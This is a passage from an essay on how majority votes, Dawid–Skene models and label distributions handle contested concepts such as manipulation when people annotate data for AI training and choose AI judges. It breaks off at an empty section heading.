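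Others think that negotiation explains only part of what happens in disputes about values. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a dispute to be genuine. Plunkett and Sundell themselves see a difficulty with the most basic evaluative words. If two people disagree about what "should" means, they can't simply negotiate over how they should use it, because they would need the disputed word to do so. Disputes about manipulation may sometimes depend on such words. The two raters disagreed about the vegetarian's guilt trip because they disagreed about whether guilt was appropriate, and it is not clear that they could treat that as a question about usage.

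One possible compromise draws on *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, in which Rast suggests that a value word has two meanings. The first is a core meaning, the minimum that speakers share because they need to coordinate. He calls the second "noumenal" and models it on Putnam's ideas. Surveys would be a reasonable way to find the core. But the core meaning of "rape" in 1800 would have included attacks by strangers and left out the acts that reformers wanted to add, so it would have been little help in deciding whether the reformers were right.

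### Would informed and reflective people agree?

A defender of aggregation can reply that the judgements that matter are those people would make if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Ball describes one such theory, which Haslanger has drawn on in earlier work. On this theory, a word refers to whatever a fully informed and rational judge would take herself to be referring to after studying the word's past use and the relevant facts.

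Marital rape is a favourable case for this reply. Many of the imagined 90% would never have heard a wife describe what had happened to her, and the husbands among them had an interest in the answer. They also treated marriage as an odd exception. If a man agreed to a wrestling match but wanted to stop halfway through, nobody would have denied that making him continue would be forcing him, despite his earlier agreement. Someone who thought about this might have begun to doubt Hale's explanation. Many legal systems have since dropped the exemption, which is some evidence that reflection leads people to such doubts.

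It isn't very strong evidence, because other things changed besides reflection. Women gained the vote, their own incomes and seats in legislatures, and campaigners put pressure on those who still disagreed. Some people may have changed their views because of an argument, and others because their old views had become embarrassing. Societies haven't all converged, either, as Kenya's law shows, though its legislators may not have been especially reflective or well informed.

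The harder case is a defender of the exemption who has all the facts. He knows the wife refused and that she suffered, and he has thought about the wrestling match, but he believes marriage is a special kind of promise. To call him uninformed, we have to name the fact he is missing. We might say he fails to see that her refusal matters. That seems true, but it makes agreement with the reformers part of being an ideal judge, which Wright's independence test rules out.

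Gallie's example of the wavering supporter gives a more general reason to doubt that ideal judges would converge, because the performance that won him over left other fans loyal to their own teams. If good reasoning works like this, two people can hear the same arguments, respond sensibly to each, and still disagree because they started from different positions. Full information also wouldn't settle which of the two painful days was worse.

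So we might expect informed judges to agree about some cases and not others. Those who had misread the conversation would correct themselves, and those who had confused two senses of a word would distinguish them. Everyone would still say that Iago manipulated Othello. Agreement about the guilt messages is less likely, because people who know everything about them can still disagree about whether a true statement can manipulate.

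Even on the ideal-judge theory, a 60% majority in an ordinary survey would be only indirect evidence. If the raters had more information, the figure might rise to 95% or fall to 30%. Researchers can try to find out by giving raters time to learn and argue, or by simulating such discussions with language models, and this may resolve much of the disagreement. If the raters were still split 60 to 40 afterwards, the theory would imply that there was no fact about whether the messages were manipulative, and a shop that needed a yes or no answer would have to decide some other way.

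## What a majority label establishes

People's judgements can be good evidence of what a word applies to even if they don't settle it, much as readings from several imprecise thermometers are evidence of the temperature. Suppose the shopping assistant's guilt messages really are manipulative, and each rater is a little more likely to notice this than to miss it. A majority of many raters will be far more reliable than any one of them. The usual argument for majority labels rests on this result, a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

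### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose every member has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is greater than one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For a group of $n$ members,

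$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum adds up the probability that exactly $k$ members are right, for every $k$ large enough to be a majority.

| Raters | Majority right if $p=0.6$ | Majority right if $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority label will be right about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, it will be right about 2% of the time, because a large group amplifies whichever tendency its members have.

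Independence is hard to get, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Raters who never speak to one another still read the same message, follow the same instructions and often have similar backgrounds, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. Suppose three quarters of an app's messages are ordinary, and each rater judges these correctly 70% of the time. The rest have a misleadingly friendly tone, and each rater judges those correctly only 30% of the time. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 raters is right about 75% of the time, since it gets nearly all the ordinary messages right and nearly all the friendly ones wrong. Adding a thousand more raters would leave the majority's accuracy at about 75%.

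The theorem also requires a correct answer for the raters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe this as its main metaphysical assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer must not depend on who votes, what they say to each other or how anyone combines their votes. It can depend on society. The theorem can therefore apply if English usage fixed the meaning of "manipulative" long before the vote, but not if a label is correct because these particular raters chose it. In that case, any majority would be right by definition, and 101 raters would be no more reliable than three.

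A researcher might instead define the correct answer as the one most of the shop's customers would give. The theorem then applies, with $p$ as the share of customers who hold the more popular view, but it shows only that a large poll is likely to identify that view correctly, which the customer from Group B does not dispute.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A simple majority counts every rater equally, although some are more careful than others and some say yes too readily. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate, without knowing the right answers, how often each observer errs. They had patient records in mind, but their model became a standard tool for combining labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, used it to merge two language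 models' classifications of programmers' use of AI.

The model describes how a set of labels might have come about. It assumes that every item has a true label that nobody sees, and that every rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. It also assumes that, given an item's true label, the raters answer independently of one another.

If we knew the true labels, we could fill in each rater's error table by counting. If we knew the error tables, we could work out which true labels were most probable. Since we know neither, the method alternates between them:

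1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater gives each answer to items of each kind. Count also how common each true label is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes's rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the answer $y_j$ to such an item, then

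$$P(\text{true label}=k\mid\text{answers})\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which this overturns a majority. To put the example in terms of manipulation, suppose that 20% of messages are manipulative and three raters have the following habits.

| Rater | Says "manipulative" when it is | Says "manipulative" when it isn't | Answer on this message |
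|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Manipulative |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Manipulative |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Not manipulative |

The probability that the message is manipulative and receives these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it isn't manipulative and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Given the labels, the probability that the message is manipulative is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters said that it was. The probability is this low because manipulation is rare, raters 1 and 2 often raise false alarms, and rater 3 seldom misses manipulation.

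Passonneau and Carpenter tried the model on a set of sentences, for each of which up to 25 online workers had picked the dictionary sense of one word. Trained students had earlier agreed poorly on many of the same words, with an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of the 45. But for 42 of the words, the model assigned a probability above 99% to 80% of the labels it inferred from the online workers. So even when a small group of raters agrees poorly, a label can be well supported once there are more raters and a way to allow for their habits.

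These probabilities assume that one of the listed senses is right. In 19% of cases for the verb "meet", a trained student had chosen "fill or meet a want or need" while the online workers mostly preferred "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense that the workers preferred. Statistics about the raters could show which of the two senses fitted the answers better, but not whether the dictionary should have separated them.

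*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model's key assumption is that raters' labels are independent given the true label, and defends this as a simplification that has proved very useful. More fundamentally, the model assumes that each item has a true label. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) present software that estimates each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". The software returns a most probable class for every item whether or not that condition holds.

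### A boundary that no group accepts

Both methods assume raters are trying, with varying success, to detect the same thing. But the three invented groups who judged the shopping assistant look for different things. Group A looks for influence that bypasses reasoning, Group B for false beliefs and Group C for pressure. If the groups are the same size, a majority vote gives the bottom row of this table.

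| | 1. Colours and music | 2. Insincere flattery | 3. Guilt messages | 4. Flattery and guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's extension is items 2, 3 and 4. At least two thirds of the raters support each label in the bottom row, but no rater agrees with all the labels. Group A thinks the extension wrongly leaves out the colours and music, Group B that it wrongly includes the guilt messages, and Group C that it wrongly includes the flattery.

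The majority's three items are exactly the ones that involve a false belief or pressure, so they coincidentally fit some philosophers' definition of manipulation as either trickery or pressure. The match would fail if the assistant also told a customer, falsely, that a jacket is waterproof, and she believed it after thinking it over carefully. Group B would call this manipulative. Group A wouldn't, because she reasoned well from a false premise, and neither would Group C. The majority label would therefore be "not manipulative", even though the false claim counts as manipulation under the trickery-or-pressure definition.

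The majority label follows the rule that an influence is manipulative if it meets at least two of the three criteria. No rater has proposed this rule or given a reason for it. It could be a good rule, and a philosopher who thinks of manipulation as a cluster of features might defend something like it, but she would need an argument besides the result of the vote.

Adding raters doesn't show which group has the better conception of manipulation. If we draw 101 raters at random from the three groups, the majority will call the guilt messages manipulative more than 99.9% of the time. That label is right if Group A or Group C has the better conception, but wrong if Group B does.

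The Dawid–Skene model can estimate that some raters are more accurate than others, which might seem to solve the problem. Suppose one rater from each group labels many items, with equal numbers of the four kinds. We can then treat each group's labels in turn as the truth and work out what error rates the model would estimate for each rater.

| Labels treated as true | Rater from Group A | Rater from Group B | Rater from Group C |
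|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's | Always right | Misses half the manipulative items | Misses half the manipulative items |
| Group B's | Says yes to everything | Always right | No better than a coin toss |
| Group C's | Says yes to everything | No better than a coin toss | Always right |

All three accounts fit the raters' answers equally well, because on each of them the four patterns of answers should be equally common, and they are. The majority's labels fit slightly worse than any of them. If we run the basic version of the method from the majority's labels, it slowly moves the colours and music into the manipulative category and ends up with Group A's extension. If we start from Group B's or Group C's labels, it leaves them unchanged. The researcher could break the tie in Group B's favour just by hiring a second rater from that group, because only Group B's labels would then explain why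 two of the raters always agree.

Majority labels are much less of a problem when raters share a criterion and differ only in how strictly they apply it. Suppose three raters judge an app by how many times it asks a departing user to stay, and they start calling it manipulative at three, six and twelve requests. A majority vote puts the boundary at six, so it labels the same apps manipulative as the middle rater does, and she can explain and defend that boundary.

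### The discursive dilemma

Majority judgements can also contradict one another even when every rater accepts the same definition. List and Pettit (2002) begin *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, another thinks there was no valid contract but the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, and the third thinks there was both a valid contract and a breach. Two of the three judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two find him not liable.

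The same can happen with labels. Slightly simplified, Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires that the influence circumvent a person's reasoning and that it do so deliberately. Three raters could apply it to a guilt message as follows.

| | Circumvents reasoning? | Deliberate? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
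| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater applies the definition correctly, but the majority's answers are inconsistent with it. A project that asks these raters only for the overall label will record the message as not manipulative, while one that asks them about the two criteria and works out the label from the majority's answers will record it as manipulative. List and Pettit call these the conclusion-driven and premise-driven approaches. The gap can be even wider with three criteria. In their example of employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, a majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but every employee is against it.

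Some other voting rule might be expected to avoid the problem, but List and Pettit proved that no rule can, if it meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap judgements with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
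- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a statement depends only on people's verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No rule for combining their judgements that meets the theorem's conditions will always produce group judgements that are complete (the group accepts each statement or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

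The table above shows why for three raters. Two accept that the message circumvents reasoning, two that it does so deliberately, and two that it isn't manipulative. A rule that ignores who the raters are and treats all statements alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule rejects them, it must accept that the message is manipulative to give a verdict on that question. But then it must also accept that the message circumvents reasoning, which it has rejected.

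A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, and labelling projects often do so without mentioning it. *IndicSafe* gave up anonymity when it let a senior reviewer settle the final labels. *CLAIM* gave up completeness when it tried to keep only the dialogues on which a majority agreed, but a bare majority does not guarantee consistency. List and Pettit show that, with two criteria and a conclusion, guaranteeing consistency requires each accepted statement to have the support of more than two thirds of the raters, which means all of them in a panel of three. A group can give up universal domain if its raters can be placed in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, as the three who counted requests can. The majority then always agrees with the middle rater, whose judgements are consistent.

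The premise-driven approach gives up systematicity, but it has strong advantages when raters share a definition. Suppose 101 raters each judge each criterion correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, and a message meets both criteria. A rater calls it manipulative only if she is right about both, which happens 36% of the time, so the majority of overall labels is almost certainly wrong. But the majorities on the separate criteria are both right about 96% of the time. For messages that fail one or both criteria, each approach is right about 98% of the time or more.

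But someone has to decide which questions count as premises. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about this, and that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Groups A, B and C could all say whether a message creates a false belief, but only Group B would agree to derive the label from the answer.

### Is the disagreement error?

What a majority label establishes depends largely on whether raters who disagree have made mistakes or are using the word differently. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this question using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three online workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had marked the words behind their choice. The workers disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training set. Of the 950 posts they disagreed about in the test set,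 405 (42.6%) divided them only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

Muhumuza and colleagues reasoned that if these splits came from careless reading, workers who chose different labels should have marked different words. They measured the overlap between two workers by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number at least one had marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, not a significant difference.

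This is reasonable evidence against careless reading as the main explanation, but weaker evidence that the workers held different values. Two people can mark the same slur and disagree about the label because one has forgotten how the instructions define hate speech. They might also share a criterion but set the threshold differently, or one might think hate speech has to attack a group while the other goes by how vicious the language is. The marked words don't show which of these happened. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three workers per post they can't distinguish different thresholds from noise, since a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

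They also trained a language model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on about 80% of the posts the workers had agreed on and 58% of those they hadn't. Some drop was to be expected, because a label that depends on which three people saw a post is hard for any model to predict. More worryingly, on posts that had split the workers between "hate speech" and "offensive", the model was on average 71% confident in its wrong answers. A majority label is the same whether the vote was three to none or two to one, so the training data contained no information about which posts had been close.

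*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used raters with a better claim to expertise. It collected 525 responses from three language models to prompts about disability, and two members of a four-person team judged whether each response was harmful. The team had experience of accessibility work, testing AI systems for failures, and living with disabilities. Kappa still averaged only 0.31. It was higher for physical harm and stereotyping, but fell to 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for responses that pitied or glorified disabled people.

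Kim and colleagues argue that vague guidelines can't explain this pattern, because the same guidelines led to agreement about the clearer categories. They conclude that disabled people themselves disagree about what counts as harm in the other categories. This is plausible, since one person may find a sympathetic reply condescending where another finds it kind, but the low figures don't prove it. The figure for pity comes from 33 responses to 11 prompts, and Passonneau and Carpenter point out that kappa can be low simply because nearly all the items belong to one category. For instance, if 95% of responses were safe, two raters who were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes would have a kappa of only about 0.25.

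The two raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, and a fifth person cast the deciding vote on each. This adjudicator was experienced in testing AI systems but had no lived experience of disability. The raters judged 17.5% of the 382 responses they agreed on to be harmful. The adjudicator judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate of harmful responses to 23.6%.

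| How the adjudicator decides the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses out of 525 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 67 | 12.8% |
| As the adjudicator actually decided | 124 | 23.6% |
| All harmful | 210 | 40.0% |

Nobody would decide every disputed case the same way, but the range shows how much of the published rate depended on one person. According to Kim and colleagues, the adjudicator noticed fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the kind of harm in question, so another adjudicator might well have produced a higher rate. The comparison between models depended less on the adjudicator. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate, Grok-3 the second highest and Phi-4 the lowest, both before and after the adjudicator's decisions. A developer who only wants to know which model does worst may therefore be able to rely on majority labels even if the harm rate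 itself is doubtful.

Neither study had raters review the cases they disagreed on. Raters who had misread an item would probably change their answers if someone pointed out the mistake, while those with a different conception of harm would keep theirs and could explain why.

### Where majority labels work

Majorities are still useful when raters use the same criteria. One of the harmful responses in *DisaBench* advised a blind person to check whether an egg was cooked by touching the hot pan. Anyone who labelled that safe had almost certainly overlooked something, and a few more raters would have corrected the mistake. Majorities of untrained people can also be good value. Passonneau and Carpenter paid about $0.33 for each label inferred from many online workers and $0.70 for one that usually came from a single trained student. They found no evidence that a trained student's answer carried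 more information than an online worker's.

Contested concepts also have clear cases. All three groups agree that flattery combined with guilt is manipulative, so if one rater in twenty disagrees, she probably clicked the wrong button, and outvoting her does no harm.

A developer can also get more out of majorities by asking narrower questions. Raters from Groups A, B and C may never agree about whether the guilt messages are manipulative, but they can agree about what would make a message false, or what it would mean for a customer to lose something by leaving. Questions like these have answers that don't depend on the vote, and raters who get them wrong have usually made an ordinary mistake, so Condorcet's reasoning applies. Someone still has to choose how to combine the answers into a label, and that choice needs a separate justification, either an argument about manipulation or a fair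 decision procedure. Some of the narrower questions will also be contested, such as whether the vegetarian's friend ought to feel guilty, and we would learn no more from a majority about those than we do about manipulation.

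## What a distribution of labels records, and how it depends on who was asked

A majority label hides how close the vote was, but a developer can avoid this by keeping all the answers. If 60 of 100 raters call the shopping assistant's guilt messages manipulative, she can record "60% yes, 40% no" and train a model to predict those shares, without declaring either group right. The 60% still depends on how she put the question and whom she asked.

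### Keeping every answer

Plank wants to keep the distribution of labels. She calls plausible differences in labelling "human label variation" and counts slips of attention as errors. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views can't all hold.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call the general approach data perspectivism. Its weak version collects many people's judgements, then reduces them to one label by vote or discussion. Its strong version keeps all the judgements for training and testing a model. The simplest way to do this is to copy each example once per judgement. If three of five raters called a message manipulative, the training data contains it five times, labelled "yes" three times and "no" twice.

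The effect on the model follows from the penalty that training usually tries to reduce, called cross-entropy:

$$L(q)=-\left[p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who said yes and $q$ is the probability the model gives to "yes". The penalty is smallest when $q=p$, so training on all five copies pushes $q$ towards 60%. A majority label replaces $p$ with 1, and the penalty keeps falling as $q$ approaches 100%. Training on majority labels therefore rewards confident predictions on messages that divided the raters.

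Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 110 works on rater disagreement. They find that researchers have moved from estimating a single true label for each item, as Dawid and Skene did, to predicting the answers of individual raters, then of groups, and most recently whole distributions. Few methods so far predict whole distributions. Testing has changed more slowly. In 2022 Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still scored them against single labels.

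The variation is worth keeping partly because much of it doesn't seem to come from carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated language models' answers. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error. If that is right, more than a fifth of all the examples involved disagreement that wasn't purely error. But somebody had to decide which judgements were errors, and raters might disagree about that too when the concept is contested.

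Low agreement doesn't show that every answer is defensible. Basile and colleagues mention a kappa of only 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides, but this doesn't mean that a tumour has several correct grades. A distribution of labels records that people gave different answers, and we need other evidence to learn why.

### Two populations with the same split

Suppose two populations each judge whether the guilt messages are manipulative, and 60% of each say "yes". In Population 1, 60% of people would accept only "yes" and 40% only "no". In Population 2, everybody finds both answers reasonable, but 60% choose "yes" if they have to pick one.

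| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60% | 0% |
| Accept only "no" | 40% | 0% |
| Find both answers reasonable | 0% | 100% |
| Choose "yes" when they must pick one | 60% | 60% |
| Include "yes" among the reasonable answers | 60% | 100% |
| Include "no" among the reasonable answers | 40% | 100% |

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choices, where a rater picks one answer, from response sets, where a rater marks every answer they find reasonable. Forced choices give the same data for both populations, while response sets show the difference. Asking more people to choose doesn't help, because the split would still be 60 to 40.

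A little algebra shows how much a forced choice can hide. Let $a$ be the share of people who accept only "yes", $c$ the share who accept both answers, and $q$ the probability that someone who accepts both picks "yes". Then

$$\text{share choosing yes}=a+qc$$

Population 1 has $a=0.6$ and $c=0$, and Population 2 has $a=0$, $c=1$ and $q=0.6$. A third population with $a=0.3$, $c=0.5$ and $q=0.6$ would also have 60% choosing "yes". If we know only that 60% chose "yes", the share who would find "yes" reasonable could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

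Plank's preference for "variation" over "disagreement" suits Population 2 well but Population 1 badly, because people in Population 1 don't think both answers can be right. If the 40% belong to Group B, who think a message has to create a false belief to be manipulative, they will say the other 60% are wrong. Neither side believes the messages are 60% manipulative, so storing the distribution isn't a compromise between their views.

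Response sets separate raters who are sure of their answer from raters who would accept either, but they don't show why the sure raters disagree. The three raters who drew the line at three, six and twelve requests to stay may all be certain about an app that makes eight, even though they disagree only about where the line falls. Groups A, B and C could produce the same response sets while holding rival conceptions.

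Raters can also interpret the word "reasonable" differently. A rater from Group B might mark only "no" because she thinks a true message cannot be manipulative, or she might mark both answers because she has read Gallie and accepts that competent people reasonably say yes. Her view of the messages is the same either way. The labels from a population of tolerant people with rival conceptions could therefore look just like those from Population 2, so a researcher would do better to ask each rater separately which answers she would accept as correct and which she could respect.

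Another approach is to test what reduces the uncertainty. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how similar pairs of words were and how toxic online comments were, using a tool that measured each person's own uncertainty ("ambiguity") separately from the differences between people ("disagreement"). They added context to ambiguous items. For items that people disagreed about, they had a new group discuss the case and write guidelines.

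In the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the tenth with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs but only 11.2% for comments. Some of these reductions may have happened anyway, because items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the second time. Still, most of the disagreement about toxicity remained. When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Perhaps people who had been unsure became surer of different answers, as we would expect if some of them had rival conceptions, though the changes are small.

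### From what raters accept to what they tick

Guerdan and colleagues turn the difference between the two populations into a general model. An earlier version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes it in detail. The model begins with a rater's stable response set, the answers she would consistently endorse if she did the task carefully. She may then slip, by overlooking an answer she would normally accept or marking one she wouldn't. Finally, if the task is a forced choice, she has to pick one answer from those left. In symbols, for a given item,

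$$O=F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters with each stable response set, $E$ gives the probability of each slip, $F$ gives the probability of picking each answer from each response set, and $O$ is the distribution of forced choices that the researcher sees.

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 50% accept both. Each rater has a 90% chance of reporting her stable response set and a 5% chance of reporting each of the other two. Raters who report both answers pick "yes" 60% of the time when they have to choose.

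| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets ($\theta^*$) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Response sets after slips ($E\theta^*$) | 30.5% | 22% | 47.5% |

The share choosing "yes" is 30.5% plus 60% of 47.5%, or 59%. Without slips it would have been 60%, so they make little difference. But because raters had to choose one answer, the result doesn't show that half of them would accept either.

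Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no errors, a researcher can recover the stable response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the options capture every possible response set. For yes-or-no questions, the researcher can easily fix this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

The model assumes that all raters are equally likely to slip, and that everyone who accepts both answers is equally likely to pick "yes". Both assumptions seem doubtful for contested concepts. A cautious person may call a message manipulative whenever she has a doubt, while someone else needs to be convinced first. If caution is more common in one group than another, the groups will give different forced choices even where their response sets are identical. A gap between two groups' answers may therefore reflect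 how they handle doubt rather than what they think manipulation is.

Even a perfect estimate of $\theta^*$ is still a distribution of opinion, so it wouldn't settle Population 1's disagreement about the guilt messages.

### Choosing an AI judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to improve how developers choose AI judges. Developers usually check how often a judge agrees with people, but this check can favour the wrong judge if people and judges handle doubtful cases differently.

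Imagine 100 messages. People agree that 40 are manipulative and that 30 are not, and they find both answers reasonable for the other 30. When they have to choose, they say "no" to those 30. Judge A finds the same answers reasonable as people do for every message, but says "yes" when both are reasonable. Judge B misses 10 of the 40 manipulative messages and thinks the 30 doubtful ones are clearly not manipulative.

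| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people's forced choices | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Makes the same decision as people, if the rule is to block whatever it is reasonable to call manipulative | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Judge B scores better under forced choice, although Judge A understands the messages just as the people do. If the rule were to block only messages that people insist are manipulative, Judge A would make 100 correct decisions and Judge B would make 90.

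Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect with nine commercial language models on eleven real rating tasks. They chose one judge by the usual forced-choice method and another by comparing response sets. The first performed as much as 31% worse. According to the notes published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge in one illustration was OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranked fourth under the forced-choice method.

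The 31% is the largest loss they found, not a typical one. Such results also depend on knowing people's response sets, which most datasets don't contain. For Civil Comments, a set of online comments, the earlier version had to assume a probability that someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", and try several values. A suggestion in the notes with the code is to have people rate about 100 items both ways, which seems an easy way to replace the assumption with evidence.

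### The threshold

If an app has to either send a message or hold it back, somebody has to choose a threshold for treating the message as manipulative. The message counts as manipulative if the share of raters who include "yes" in their response sets reaches that threshold. Guerdan and colleagues call the threshold $\tau$ (tau) and describe it as a policy decision. In Civil Comments, for instance, a threshold of 0.5 separated toxic comments from the rest.

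A threshold is a boundary, so keeping the distribution only postpones the question of where the boundary lies. The shopping assistant is an example of this if the three groups are equally large and each person accepts only one answer per item.

| Item | Share saying yes | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colours and music | 33% | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
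| 2. Insincere flattery | 67% | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| 3. Guilt messages | 67% | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| 4. Flattery and guilt | 100% | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The same answers put four, three or one of the items inside the boundary, depending on $\tau$. A threshold of 0.5 is as much a choice as 0.3, though it can look neutral because majority votes use it.

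The developer also has to choose what to compare with the threshold. In Population 1, 60% of people accept "yes", and all of them accept only "yes". In Population 2, 100% accept "yes", but 0% accept only "yes". With $\tau=0.7$, a developer who counts everyone who accepts "yes" would block the guilt messages in Population 2 and allow them in Population 1. If she lowered $\tau$ to 0.5 and counted only people who accept nothing but "yes", she would do the opposite. She can apply either rule using the response sets, but she still needs a reason to prefer one.

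### Whose answers count

The share of people who say yes also depends on who they are. If a population contains several groups, then

$$\text{share saying yes}=\sum_g w_g f_g(x)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of the population that belongs to group $g$, and $f_g(x)$ is the share of that group who say yes to item $x$. The rates $f_g(x)$ come from what each group thinks. The weights $w_g$ come from whoever recruited the raters.

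In the shopping example every rate is 0 or 1, so the formula is simple. Only Group A calls the colours and music manipulative, so the share saying yes to item 1 is $w_A$. Everyone except Group C says yes to the flattery, a share of $1-w_C$, and everyone except Group B says yes to the guilt messages, a share of $1-w_B$. All three groups say yes to item 4. The set of items that a majority calls manipulative therefore changes whenever any group's share of the raters crosses one half.

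| Mix of raters | Items that a majority calls manipulative |
|---|---|
| No group is more than half | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Group A is more than half | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Group B is more than half | 2 and 4 |
| Group C is more than half | 3 and 4 |

If one group has more than half the raters, the majority vote follows that group's boundary. Otherwise it gives the boundary that none of the groups accepts, as it did when they were equally large. A small change in the mix of raters can therefore change the label. With 20 raters from Group A, 45 from Group B and 35 from Group C, 55% say that the guilt messages are manipulative. If the researcher happens to replace ten of the raters from Group C with ten from Group B, the figure falls to 45% and the majority label becomes "not manipulative", even though nobody has changed her mind and the messages are the same.

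Real groups are rarely unanimous, but the same reasoning applies. The overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Whatever the mix of groups, the item is inside the boundary if every group's rate is above $\tau$ and outside if every group's rate is below $\tau$. When $\tau$ lies between the lowest and highest rates, some mixes put the item inside and others put it outside. We can then call the label an artifact of the sample, in the sense that a different mix of the same groups, with their opinions unchanged, would reverse it.

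For two groups the formula also tells us where the label changes. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other say yes, a majority says yes once the first group makes up more than

$$w=\frac{0.5-0.3}{0.8-0.3}=0.4$$

of the raters.

The label depends on the mix of raters, but it doesn't follow that changing the mix makes the messages manipulative. If Group B has the right conception of manipulation, the guilt messages were never manipulative.

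### More raters or different raters

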